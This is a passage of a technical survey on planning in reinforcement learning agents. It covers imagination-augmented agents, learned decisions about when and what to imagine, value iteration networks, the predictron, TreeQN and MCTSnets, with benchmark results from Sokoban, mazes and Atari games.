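The reverse test is to give an agent an accurate model without training it to interpret the results. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) did this with nine general-purpose models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families that handle text and images. In Sokoban and three other environments, the models could try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting. Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed level for one, and rose by one or two percentage points for two. In Sokoban, GPT-5 improved from 6% to 14%, but no other model exceeded 3%.

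Qian and colleagues found that the agents often misread the simulated outcomes or planned repeatedly without making progress. Forcing them to simulate before acting lowered their scores further. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are dated, but they show that accurate predictions are of little use to an agent that cannot interpret them. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) applies an approach like I2A's to language agents, conditioning their decisions on rollouts from a learned world model. It trains that model on the agent's own attempts as well as expert demonstrations, so the model also covers actions an expert would not take.

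### How many imagined steps does I2A need?

Weber and colleagues also compared I2A with MCTS by counting the imagined steps each used per level.

| Planner | Levels solved | Imagined steps per level |
|---|---|---|
| I2A | 87% | About 1,400 |
| I2A with rehearsal | 95% | About 4,000 |
| MCTS | 87% | About 25,000 |
| MCTS | 95% | About 100,000 |

The first figure fits the design, since 25 imagined steps for each of about 50 to 60 moves comes to about 1,400. In the version with rehearsal, I2A played the whole level up to ten times inside an almost perfect model, then played its first successful attempt in the real game. It solved only 83% of levels on the first rehearsal, compared with 87% in the real game, because the model differed slightly from the real rules.

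By this count, MCTS needed about 18 times as many imagined steps as I2A for the same success rate. MCTS had a perfect model and a trained value network, but it selected actions with UCT and had no learned policy to narrow the search. Its value network was also trained on games played by an agent that solved only about 60% of levels. I2A's rollouts, by contrast, followed a policy distilled from I2A itself. Some of I2A's saving may therefore come from having a learned policy, as AlphaZero's fixed search also does, rather than from learned aggregation.

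The averages also omit the levels that each planner failed to solve. In *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) estimated the total number of imagined steps for 1,000 levels, including the failures. The total is about 30 million for MCTS at an 87% solve rate and about 5.3 million for I2A with rehearsal, which used 1.5 million of its steps on the 50 levels it never solved.

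Orseau and colleagues had a fixed search of their own, called LevinTS, that does use a learned policy. It always explores next the sequence of moves with the lowest value of

d / π

where d is the number of moves and π is the probability that the policy gives to the whole sequence. The number of states it explores before finding a solution can't exceed the value of d / π for that solution. If a solution has 40 moves and the policy gives each one a probability of 0.95, π is about 0.13 and the limit is about 311 states.

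On levels from the same generator, LevinTS solved 95% after exploring an average of about 168 states per level, far fewer than I2A's 4,000 imagined steps. The remaining 5% were much harder. With a little noise added to its policy, LevinTS solved all 1,000 levels after exploring about 5 million states in total, close to the number of steps I2A used to solve 950. LevinTS used the exact rules and found a complete solution before its first move, whereas the MCTS program had to commit to a move after every 500 simulations. Orseau and colleagues therefore caution against a direct comparison.

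MCTS also seems to be a weak baseline for Sokoban. In *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, Orseau and Lelis (2021) trained several fixed searches from scratch on the puzzle. Their best method, which combined a learned policy with a learned heuristic, solved all 1,000 test levels with about 1,500 expansions per level (an expansion generates every successor of one state). A version of MCTS with the PUCT rule solved 229.

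The number of imagined steps also doesn't measure running time. At each step, I2A had to generate an image and process it with a convolutional network, while the MCTS program used a perfect simulator and gave its value network a compact description of the board. I2A was several times slower per real move than an agent without a model, though always less than ten times slower.

### One model for five games

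In Sokoban, the agent used its model for a single task. Weber and colleagues also designed MiniPacman, a small maze game with food, ghosts and power pills that briefly let the player eat the ghosts. They defined five tasks with the same maze and movements but different rewards. In Avoid, the player gains points by staying alive and loses points for eating anything. In Hunt and Ambush, most of the reward comes from eating ghosts.

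The researchers used one world model for all five tasks but trained a separate agent for each. The model predicted the next image and events such as eating a ghost. Multiplying each predicted event by its value in the current task gave the reward. The table shows scores after 300 million steps.

| Task | I2A | Copy-model agent | Standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 859 | 919 | 192 |
| Avoid | 23 | 3 | −16 |
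| Hunt | 334 | 33 | −35 |
| Ambush | 294 | −30 | −40 |
| Rush (eat the power pills) | 214 | 178 | 1.3 |

The copy-model agent, which imagines nothing, beat I2A in the regular game and came fairly close in Rush. Most of I2A's lead over the standard agent in those two tasks must therefore come from its larger network and extra processing. But I2A beat the copy-model agent in Hunt and Ambush, where rewards are rare and the player has to anticipate where the ghosts will go. It scored ten times as much in Hunt, and in Ambush it was the only agent with a positive score.

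### Imagining without drawing pictures

Generating a full image at every imagined step takes a lot of computation in Atari games, whose screens are larger and more detailed. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning*, found that I2A required too much computation to run on Ms. Pac-Man with a model that predicts image after image. They replaced that model with a state-space model, which encodes the recent images once as a compact state and then predicts each new state from the previous state and an action. I2A's encoder reads these states directly, so the agent can imagine futures without generating images. MuZero's hidden states later served a similar purpose but, unlike these, were not trained to reproduce the screen.

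The compact models ran 5.2 times as fast as the basic image-by-image model. A version that also skipped ahead several frames at a time was 13.6 times as fast. With these jumps, two to four imagined steps covered 24 to 48 frames of the game.

In a simplified Ms. Pac-Man with five actions, every I2A agent that used a trained model beat the agent without one. Agents that read the model's compact states directly also did much better than one that turned each state back into an image and processed it again, so in this case skipping the images improved decisions as well as speed.

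Buesing and colleagues compared two kinds of state-space model. A stochastic model samples one possible future, so a ghost at a junction turns either left or right. A deterministic model makes a single prediction that blurs the possible futures together, sometimes splitting a ghost in two. The stochastic model predicted the games more accurately, but agents with the deterministic model scored far higher. Buesing and colleagues suspect that five rollouts were too few to cover the range of possible futures, so the encoder received a different, noisy input each time. An agent with few rollouts may do better with predictions that are wrong in a consistent way than with accurate samples that vary.

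They also tested whether the agent could learn which rollouts to request. Distillation trains the rollout policy to copy the agent's behaviour, but the most informative action to imagine may be one the agent would not take. Training the choice by policy gradient would have required assigning credit to each imagined action, which they expected to make learning slow.

They got around this by giving the model the rollout policy's action probabilities, such as 0.7 for up and smaller numbers for the other four actions. Normally, the policy samples one action, and the model receives a 1 for that action and a 0 for the rest. With probabilities as input, a small change in the rollout policy causes a small change in the predicted states, and backpropagation can trace the effect through the frozen model. Because the model was trained only on ones and zeros, its predictions for values in between may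 be unreliable, so Buesing and colleagues tried adding a penalty that pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

Another of their designs lets the agent influence the imagined outcomes as well as the actions. A new network, trained to help the agent decide, replaces the part of the model that sets how likely each outcome is. The agent could, for instance, learn to imagine ghosts that behave more dangerously than the real ones, so that it chooses a safer route.

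With the deterministic models, even a random rollout policy did well. Distillation did better, and the learned requests narrowly beat distillation. With the stochastic models, the agent that learned its requests improved slowly at first but finished ahead. In all these experiments, the agent produced five rollouts of a set length before every move, so it could learn which actions to imagine but not how much to imagine.

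## Can an agent learn what to imagine and when to stop?

I2A takes as many imagined steps before an obvious move as before a difficult one. To vary that number sensibly, an agent has to weigh how much another imagined step might improve its decision against the computing time the step would take. Metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, treats each computation as an action that uses computing time. J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed the idea in 1968, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012). Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it around 1990 and used it to control a program that played the board game Othello.

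### What is an imagined step worth?

Suppose a safe action is worth 0.6, and another action is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1. The second action averages 0.5, so an agent that can't look ahead takes the safe one. If the agent can first imagine the second action and see its true value, it gets 0.9 half the time and falls back on 0.6 the other half, for an average of 0.75. The imagined step raises the expected outcome by 0.15, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for taking it is smaller than 0.15.

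Imagining an action helps only because the result might change the decision. If the safe action were worth 0.95, imagining the other action would gain nothing, because no result could beat 0.95.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the general definition of what Russell and Wefald called the value of computation. It is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs a computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computations involved. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, and when none has a positive value, it stops and acts.

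Hay and colleagues write this as a decision problem in its own right. The state is the list of results so far. At each point, the agent can pay c for another computation, or stop and take the action that looks best. The worth of a strategy is

E[ maxᵢ μᵢ − c·N ]

where μᵢ is the expected value of action i given the results, and N is the number of computations.

Finding the best strategy for choosing what to imagine and when to stop is harder than solving the original planning problem, and *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) concludes that doing so exactly is impractical. A common shortcut is to assume that the agent will perform at most one more computation, but this tends to make it stop too early. Suppose a path worth 1 leads through two doors, each open with probability one half, and the safe alternative is worth 0.6. If the agent imagines the first door and finds it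 open, the path is still worth only 0.5 on average, so checking that door alone can't change the decision. But both doors are open a quarter of the time, so an agent willing to check both gets an average of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7, before accounting for the effort of imagining. It stops if the first door is shut, so it imagines 1.5 steps on average. Planning is therefore worthwhile if each step reduces the payoff by less than about 0.067.

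This theory also shows a mismatch between the problem of choosing simulations and UCT, the MCTS selection rule taken from the study of slot machines. A gambler loses money on a bad machine, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues argue that UCT therefore examines moves with low estimates too rarely, and that it provides no way to decide when to stop.

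One program replaced UCT at the root of the search tree with an estimate of the value of further simulations. It stopped searching when that estimate fell below a threshold and saved the unused simulations for later moves. In 9×9 Go, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against a version that used UCT throughout. Below the root, it still used UCT for lack of a better method. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that such methods treat each root action as if its value were fixed, although that value depends on what the agent does next. The paper extends the calculation to later actions, but only to a depth chosen in advance.

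An agent can avoid these calculations by learning from experience. If each imagined step carries a reward penalty, ordinary reinforcement learning can train the agent to imagine only when the benefit tends to outweigh the penalty.

### A metacontroller for single decisions

In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017) trained such an agent on a task with a single decision. A spaceship has enough fuel to fire its thrusters once and must reach its mothership 11 time steps later, while the gravity of up to five planets bends its path.

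A controller network proposes a force. A manager network decides whether to test the proposal in a world model or carry it out. If the agent tests it, a memory network records the proposal and the predicted result, and the controller tries again, up to ten times. The manager learns by REINFORCE to minimise

final error + τ · (number of imagined steps)

where τ is the price of a step.

For comparison, the researchers trained agents that always took a fixed number of imagined steps. With five planets, an agent that imagined nothing had an average error of 0.583. The best fixed number of steps cut this to 0.117 with an accurate learned model and to 0.068 with an exact simulator. Even a crude learned model reduced it to 0.375. With one or two planets, the agents gained little from imagining more than two or three steps, but with four or five planets, they needed at least five to eight.

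The metacontroller learned to take more steps on harder scenes. Its combined penalty for error and imagination was 11% lower than the best fixed-step agent's with the learned model and 15% lower with the simulator (medians across the imagination penalties tested). It had a lower error than any fixed-step agent even when the penalty for imagination was close to zero, which suggests that stopping after finding a good solution helps.

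The manager did less well when it had to choose between two models. It usually picked the more accurate one, but only 9% of the trained versions beat the best fixed-step agent. Hamrick and colleagues partly blame a training bonus for varied choices, which encouraged the manager to keep imagining when it should have acted.

### The Imagination-based Planner

In a single decision, every imagined step starts from the same real state. A plan with several actions raises the further question of which state to imagine from. Pascanu and colleagues designed the Imagination-based Planner (IBP) to learn this as well. It has four parts:

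- The manager chooses whether to act or imagine, and which state to imagine from.
- The controller takes a state and proposes an action, which may be real or imagined.
- The imagination is the agent's world model.
- The memory is an LSTM that adds each result to the plan context, a list of numbers summarising what the agent has done and imagined so far.

The manager and the controller both read the plan context, so each imagined result can influence what the agent imagines next and which action it finally takes. Pascanu and colleagues compared three strategies that differ only in where an imagined step may start.

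| Strategy | Starting point of each imagined step | Resulting plan |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | The real state | Several alternatives, each one step deep |
| n-step | The last imagined state | A single chain |
| Tree | The real state or any state imagined since the last real action | A branching tree |

In the spaceship experiments, the tree strategy was more limited because the manager could start imagining only from the real state or the last imagined one. One pass of the agent's loop then goes as follows.

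1. The manager reads the real state and the plan context. It chooses to act, to imagine from the real state, or to continue from the last imagined state.
2. The controller reads the chosen state and the plan context, and outputs an action.
3. If the manager chose to imagine, the world model predicts the result. If it chose to act, the environment carries out the action, and the next plan starts from the new real state. An agent that has used up its allowance of imagined steps has to act.
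4. The memory adds the choice, the action and the result to the plan context, and the loop starts again.

Suppose the first imagined thrust sends the ship into the pull of a planet. The manager can then return to the real state, and the controller, which now has the bad result in its plan context, proposes a different thrust. If this one leads to open space, the manager can test a second thrust from there. When the manager decides to act, the controller produces an action from the real state and the plan context. This action doesn't have to be one it imagined, and no fixed rule picks the best branch, so the agent learns how to aggregate the imagined results as well as how to search.

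### How the parts learn

The parts train at the same time but on different signals. The world model learns to predict the next state from the agent's real moves.

The manager learns by REINFORCE because its choices are discrete. Its reward is the negative of the sum of the task loss and a penalty for imagining. This penalty can stay constant or increase during the episode, in which case planning early is penalized less than planning late.

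The controller's thrusts are continuous, and a small change in a thrust slightly changes where the ship ends up. Training can therefore treat the manager's choices as fixed, unroll the whole sequence of real and imagined actions, and backpropagate the final error through the world model and the memory. An imagined action gets credit if its result, stored in the plan context, leads to a better real action later.

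Only the manager is penalized for using imagination. The controller and memory are trained to reduce the task loss alone, so they learn to make good use of however many imagined steps the manager selects.

### Results with spaceships and mazes

The planner's spaceship task had five planets and up to three thruster firings, each followed by 11 time steps of drifting. Strong thrusts used fuel, and random noise made them less precise. The agent often used its first two firings to reach open space, where gravity is easier to predict, and the third to head for the mothership.

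The task loss fell as Pascanu and colleagues allowed more imagined steps per action. The agent with no imagined steps still used the world model to compute gradients in training, so the improvement came from using the model before acting. But the researchers ran no control like I2A's copy-model agent, so some of the gain may have come from the extra passes through the network.

As the penalty for imagining increased, the agent imagined less and eventually stopped, and its task loss rose. At both fuel penalties, chains of imagined steps gave better results than one-step imagination, and trees gave the best results, especially when the agent was allowed to imagine more steps.

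The maze experiment, which Pascanu and colleagues call preliminary, tested whether a manager could learn to search differently in different places. Each maze had several possible goals, and the agent had to use a single table of action values for all of them. The table could not show which goal was active, so the best policy without imagination was to head for the nearest one. By imagining steps, the agent could find the active goal before it moved.

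In one test, the researchers used a fixed search policy that always expanded the most promising state. With enough imagined steps, the agent reached all three goals it had trained on and a fourth it had never seen.

The researchers then trained one manager across several mazes in which the wall layout gave a clue to the number of possible goals. Every agent that used imagination could imagine up to four steps per move. One-step imagination didn't reach far enough to tell some goals apart, and an agent that imagined a single chain of steps couldn't go back to check a second goal. The learned tree strategy earned an average reward about 25% closer to the optimum than either.

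The manager in these mazes could only continue from the last imagined state or restart from the real one. If two paths share their first three moves, the agent has to imagine those moves again to compare what follows, which uses up most of a budget of four imagined moves. In larger mazes of 7 by 7 squares, the agent did poorly until the researchers let it imagine two or four moves at a time.

People also designed much of the maze agent by hand. Its world model was perfect, its controller was a table, and its memory added up the changes that imagined steps made to the table. The experiment therefore tested a learned search policy, but not whether a neural network could learn to combine the results of imagined steps. All the problems were small, and neither experiment compared the planner with a standard search method such as MCTS.

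### When thinking takes time

Few later agents learn as many of these decisions at once. Thinker, a 2023 agent that learns which actions to imagine, takes a fixed number of imagined steps before each real one. Other agents learn when to imagine but then follow a set pattern.

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained a recurrent network to return repeatedly to a hidden goal in a small maze. Each episode lasted 20 seconds. A real move took 400 milliseconds and a rollout of up to eight imagined moves took 120 milliseconds, so a wasted rollout left less time to collect rewards. The researchers chose these two durations, but they did not have to choose a separate penalty for imagining.

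The trained agent chose a rollout about 30% of the time, and did so more often when it was far from the goal or had just arrived at a new starting point. It collected fewer rewards when the researchers blocked its rollouts. It also did worse when they kept the number of rollouts the same but shuffled their timing, so the agent had learned when to plan as well as how much.

They also ran a control that Pascanu and colleagues had not, in which the agent performed rollouts but received no information from them. Most of the benefit disappeared, which rules out extra computation as the main cause. The agent became more likely to take a rollout's first move if the rollout reached the goal, and less likely if it failed.

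Jensen and colleagues gave the same task to 94 people, who also thought longest when far from the goal and at the start of a new route. The correlation between a person's thinking time and the agent's probability of planning in the same position was 0.19, and it fell to 0.07 after allowing for distance to the goal. The agent's planning probability therefore accounts for only a small part of the variation in how long people think.

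Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysing more than 12 million chess games. For each position, they used the chess engine Stockfish to find the best move with a very shallow search and with a deep one. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in estimated chance of winning between the two moves.

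Players spent longer on positions where this benefit was higher. As it rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time increased by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The relationship was modestly stronger among better players. This is consistent with people learning when to think as they gain expertise, but the study did not follow players as they improved.

A player can't know how much thinking will help until they have done it. Russek and colleagues therefore also estimated the expected benefit, given how uncertain each move's value was after the shallow search. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players thought longer in uncertain positions even when the first move they would have considered turned out to be the best, as the value of computation implies they should.

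### Choosing which state to examine

Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, trained an agent that chooses both which states to examine and when to stop. The agent must find a rewarding path through a branching graph. It incurs a penalty for each query, and it can query any state whose predecessor it has already examined. A world model then returns that state's reward and the states that follow it. The agent can therefore jump between branches without imagining the shared part of the path again, which the IBP in the mazes could not do.

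A single recurrent network chooses the queries, interprets the answers and picks the final route. It learns all three using REINFORCE with a baseline, from a reward that includes a penalty for each query. The network had no built-in search rule, but it learned to favour unexamined states at the end of paths with high rewards so far, much as a hand-written best-first search would. This preference grew stronger when the penalty was larger.

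The agent combined results in a less conventional way. A good reward raised the agent's preference for the preceding state, but a bad reward did not lower it, even when the alternative was also bad. A standard backup would carry both good and bad rewards back to the earlier state. Chen and colleagues found that the agent's optimism had little effect on its behaviour.

The agent also queried some early states more than once, as people did in the same task. A classical search stores every result exactly, so it never needs to repeat a query, but a recurrent network has to keep everything in a limited memory. The graphs were small and the world model was exact, so the experiment doesn't show whether this kind of search would work on a problem as large as Sokoban.

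### Language agents that pay to plan

A language model can write a plan as text, and each token, or word fragment, takes computation to write. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) first varied how often an untrained agent planned in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a graph-search task. In both, the agent did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency. In the graph task, the agent that planned before every move also retraced its steps the most, which suggests that frequent new plans kept changing its direction.

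Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, so the researchers trained a smaller model to decide when to plan. It first learned to imitate 1,024 Crafter games in which a larger model planned every 2 to 12 steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded success in the game and penalized the tokens in each plan. The trained agent scored slightly higher than the untrained larger model, 0.387 to 0.379, while writing 85% fewer tokens.

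Without the imitation stage, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to choose when to plan did worse than one trained never to plan. An agent can learn the value of planning only if some of its early plans help, and poor plans rarely do.

*Imagine-then-Plan* applies a similar charge to rollouts in a learned world model. To get initial training examples, it takes states from expert demonstrations and tries several rollout lengths k in each. It selects the one with the highest

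log p(expert's action | state, k-step rollout) − λ·k

where λ is the price of a step. A longer rollout wins only if it makes the expert's action sufficiently more likely. The agent learns to predict these lengths, then adjusts them by reinforcement learning, with the same kind of charge for each imagined step.

In text-based household tasks, the agent succeeded more often and used fewer tokens than one that chose its rollout lengths at random, so its advantage came from matching the length to the situation. With fixed lengths, success peaked at three steps and then fell as the world model's errors built up. In Hay and colleagues' theory, a computation that uses no resources can never make decisions worse on average, because the agent knows how far to trust the result. An agent that trusts a faulty model too much lacks this guarantee, so it has a reason to stop even when imagining further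 uses no resources.

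## Can a planning algorithm be built into a neural network and then trained?

The Imagination-based Planner had to learn from scratch how to record and combine its imagined results, because the LSTM that stored them had no structure specific to planning. Other researchers started with a working planning algorithm, wrote its steps as neural network operations, and trained the whole network by backpropagation. The algorithm determines the order of the operations, and training sets the numbers they use.

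### Value iteration as a neural network

Value iteration, a method from the 1950s, computes the value of every state at once. It starts with a guess, usually 0 everywhere, and repeats the update

V_{n+1}(s) = max_a [ R(s,a) + γ · Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) · V_n(s') ]

where R(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s, and P(s'|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s'. With enough passes, the values converge on those of the best possible policy.

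Suppose a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, leads to a goal. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, other moves give none, and γ is 0.9. After the first pass, C has a value of 1. After the second, B has a value of 0.9, and after the third, A has a value of 0.81. The goal's influence on the values spreads by one square per pass, so it takes 60 passes to reach a square 60 moves away. The method needs no rule for choosing which states and actions to consider, because each pass covers all of them.

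Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) observed in *Value Iteration Networks* that a convolutional network can carry out this update when the states form a grid. A convolution slides a filter, a small table of weights, across the grid and computes a weighted sum around each square. For the action "right", a filter with a weight of 0.9 on the right-hand neighbour and 0 elsewhere gives the discounted value of moving right from every square. Each action has its own filter, which produces a map of values for that action. Max-pooling then keeps the highest value at each square across these maps to form the new value map.

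A value iteration network (VIN) chooses an action in three stages.

1. A convolutional network turns the observation, such as an image of a maze, into a map of rewards R.
2. The network repeats the convolution and max-pooling K times with the same weights. For each action a, it computes Q_a = W_a^R ∗ R + W_a^V ∗ V, where ∗ is convolution and the W are filters, and then sets V to the maximum of Q_a over the actions.
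3. It reads the action values at the agent's own square, and a final layer turns them into action probabilities.

In a value iteration network (VIN), people choose the grid, the form of the update and the number of passes, K, and training sets the reward map, the filters and the final layer. The error in the chosen action propagates back through all K passes, so the VIN learns its world model by planning with it, without separate training in predicting the next state.

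Tamar and colleagues trained VINs to imitate shortest paths on maps with random obstacles, then tested them on new maps. They compared the VINs with two convolutional networks that had no planning module, one of which had a first filter wide enough to cover the whole map. The table shows how often each network reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

| Map size | VIN | Convolutional network | Network with map-wide filter |
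|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest maps, the network with the map-wide filter predicted single moves slightly better than the VIN, with an error rate of 9% compared with 11%. But it completed far fewer routes, because it made mistakes that ruined them, while the VIN's errors fell on less important parts of the route.

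A VIN is also deeper than the networks it outperformed, so Tamar and colleagues tested whether depth explained the result. They gave each of the K passes its own weights, which kept the depth but let each pass perform a different computation. Success on 16×16 maps fell from 99.3% to 95.6% with the full training data, and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of it. Sharing weights across passes therefore helps, especially when there are few training examples.

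VINs also learned by trial and error, without shortest paths to copy. On 16×16 maps, they solved 82.5% of test cases, compared with 33.1% for a convolutional network.

In a more realistic test, the VIN planned routes across overhead images of Mars, where it had to avoid slopes of 10 degrees or more without height data. It succeeded 84.8% of the time. An obstacle detector followed by an ordinary planner succeeded 90.3% of the time, but the researchers had trained that detector on the true slope of each patch of ground. The VIN learned what counted as an obstacle from example routes alone.

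Planning helped less when an agent followed links on a version of Wikipedia for schools. Starting from the site's root page, the VIN succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries, compared with 1,025 for a network without planning. Starting from random pages, where an agent may have to return to the root before it can approach its target, the VIN succeeded on 346 of 4,000 queries, compared with 304 for the other network.

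### Walls and long routes

A VIN uses the same filters at every square, so its model cannot represent walls blocking movement. If "right" leads to the next square in open space, it also does so when that square is a wall. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) identifies this assumption, that every action is available in every state, as a weakness of the design. VINs compensate by giving obstacles a large negative reward, which lowers the estimated value of routes through them.

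Long routes are a second difficulty because they need many passes, which make the network very deep. *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (2017) used VINs to plan on maps built from an agent's camera images, but describes the basic version as impractical for long routes. Its planner worked on a coarse map first and then refined the result at a finer scale.

In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) questioned whether the network needed to imitate value iteration. They kept the grid and the repeated local updates, but replaced max-pooling with an LSTM. Each square holds a list of numbers instead of one value, and the network learns the rule for aggregating information from neighbouring squares as well as its model.

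In 15×15 mazes, this gated network found the shortest path from 99.2% of squares, compared with 93.9% for a VIN. The gap grew when both trained on only 10,000 mazes, to 97.8% against 90.3% for the VIN, although Lee and colleagues had expected value iteration's structure to help most when data were scarce. VINs were also unstable in training, and their results varied more between runs. Lee and colleagues concluded that a good path-planning network doesn't need the VIN's structure, although they acknowledged that the VIN's training problems might have hidden some benefit.

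For longer mazes, however, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) returned to value iteration in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* and addressed both of the method's difficulties. Their network, DT-VIN, computes a separate filter for each square from the part of the maze around it, so its model can represent walls. To train thousands of layers, they check the network's answer at intermediate layers as well as at the end. If the shortest path has 40 moves, information about the goal needs about 40 passes to reach the start, so they apply the extra checks only from the 40th layer onwards.

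The table shows success rates by the length of the shortest path. Highway VIN is an earlier design that uses shortcut connections to train up to 300 layers.

| Network | 35×35 maze, 1–100 moves | 35×35 maze, 200–300 moves | 100×100 maze, 1–600 moves | 100×100 maze, 1,200–1,800 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 68% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Gated network | 96% | 0% | 76% | 0% |
| Highway VIN | 91% | 54% | 69% | 0% |
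| DT-VIN | 100% | 99.8% | 99.98% | 89% |

The gated network's advantage over the VIN disappears on long routes. Comparing the gated network with DT-VIN doesn't isolate the effect of value iteration, because DT-VIN also had the intermediate checks, which require the length of the shortest path for every training example. In the largest mazes, memory limits kept the gated network to 600 layers, while DT-VIN used 5,000. Removing either the separate filters or the intermediate checks made DT-VIN worse.

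Conventional methods also solve these mazes easily. Wang and colleagues computed the path lengths with Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths exactly. A trained planner is more useful when the map or the costs have to come from images, as on Mars. DT-VIN also performed best in a three-dimensional version of the mazes based on the video game Doom, but a separate network first turned the first-person views into a map.

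### Planning without a map

A VIN needs a grid square for every state. That works when the state is one agent's position, but a Sokoban state also includes the position of every box. A worker and four boxes can occupy an otherwise empty 10×10 grid in about 376 million ways. Later designs therefore simulate a limited number of futures, using hidden states that need not correspond to places on a map.

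Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, built a network that unrolls one chain of hidden states. At each imagined step, its model outputs a next state, a reward r, a discount γ and a value v. Stopping after k steps gives the estimate

g_k = r₁ + γ₁·(r₂ + γ₂·(… + γ_{k−1}·(r_k + γ_k·v_k)))

The predictron computes a value estimate for every depth up to a limit, 16 in the main experiments, and takes a weighted average of them. At each depth, a learned number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight passes on to deeper estimates. If λ is 0.8 at depth 0 and 0.5 at depth 1, and the chain ends at depth 2, the three estimates get weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The weights depend on the hidden state, so some predictions can rely on a longer rollout than others.

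The single chain and the formula for adding up rewards are fixed. Training sets the model, the values and the weights by comparing the estimates with the total reward that actually followed. An imagined step doesn't have to match one real step, and in a maze experiment an imagined step often covered several moves.

The predictron's model has no actions, so it can predict how a process will turn out but cannot plan a sequence of choices. It can still help with a single decision, such as the opening shot in a simulated game of pool. The researchers had it rate 256 possible shots and played the one it rated highest. Over 50 games, the chosen shots pocketed 27 balls, compared with 10 for an equally deep convolutional network.

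Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, added actions. TreeQN encodes the current observation as a hidden state, imagines every action from it, then every action from each result, down to a set depth. Learned functions supply the next states, rewards and values. A fixed rule carries the values back up the tree by combining the action values x₁, x₂ and so on at each state as

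Σᵢ xᵢ · e^{xᵢ} / Σⱼ e^{xⱼ}

This average gives more weight to better actions. With two actions worth 1 and 0, it gives 0.73. The average sends some gradient through every branch, while a plain maximum would give 1 and training would adjust only the best branch. TreeQN outputs a value for each action. Its companion, ATreeC, turns these values into action probabilities and is trained by policy gradient.

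TreeQN simulates every possible action at each step, so its tree grows quickly with depth. With ten actions, a depth of three takes 1,110 simulated steps. In a box-pushing game similar to Sokoban, TreeQN did better with depths of two and three than with one, while ATreeC did about equally well at every depth. In Atari games, greater depth made little consistent difference. On Seaquest, a submarine game, TreeQN scored 9,302 at depth one and 8,241 at depth two, while a similar agent without a tree scored 3,465.

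This pattern suggests that much of the benefit came from splitting each value into an immediate reward and a future value, and less from looking ahead. Farquhar and colleagues also found that agents often did not follow the branches their trees rated highest, so the branches were not reliable plans even though training had made the tree's calculations useful for choosing the next action. Adding a training signal for accurate reward predictions improved results, but adding one for accurate hidden states did not.

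*Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) describes TreeQN as a precursor to later agents that plan with hidden states. TreeQN always expanded the whole tree, so its search policy remained fixed.

### How MCTSnets replace the rules of tree search

MCTSnet (Guez et al.) learns which branches to follow as well as how to combine the results. As in MCTS, each simulation runs from the root to a new leaf and back, but MCTSnet replaces the statistics at each node with a memory vector h of 128 numbers. Four networks read and write these vectors.

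| Part of the search | MCTS with a value network | MCTSnet |
|---|---|---|
| Record at each node | Visit counts and mean results | Memory vector h |
| Selection | Formula such as UCT | Simulation policy network turns h into action probabilities |
| Evaluation of a new leaf | Value network gives one number | Embedding network turns the state into its first h |
| Backup | Running average | Backup network updates h at each node on the path |
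| Final choice | Most-visited action | Readout network turns the root's h into action probabilities |

A simulation starts at the root. The simulation policy reads the memory vector there and samples an action, and an exact simulator returns the next state and reward. This continues until the search reaches a state it has not visited. The embedding network then gives that state its first memory vector, and the search works back up the path, updating each parent by

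h_parent ← h_parent + g · f

The backup network takes the parent's vector, the child's vector, the action and the reward as inputs. It outputs f, a proposed change to the parent's vector, and g, a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that change to apply. Nodes off the path keep their old vectors. After the last simulation, the readout network chooses a real action from the root's vector alone.

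A vector can hold information that an average loses. In the small tree used earlier to illustrate MCTS, averaging marked down a whole branch because of one bad continuation. A backup network could learn to record that the continuation is bad without marking down the whole branch.

The gate also makes training more stable. A simpler backup network that computed the whole new vector directly did worse with 10 simulations and became numerically unstable with more than 25. Repeated updates could make its values grow without limit, while the gated version can start by changing the memory very little.

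In its simplest form, the simulation policy sees only the current node's vector. A stronger version scores each action as

w₀ · log μ(s,a) + w₁ · u(h_s, h_child)

where μ is a prior from a small policy network, as in PUCT, and u is another network that compares the node's memory with that of the child the action leads to. The weights w₀ and w₁ set the balance between the prior and what the search has found so far.

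### How each simulation gets credit

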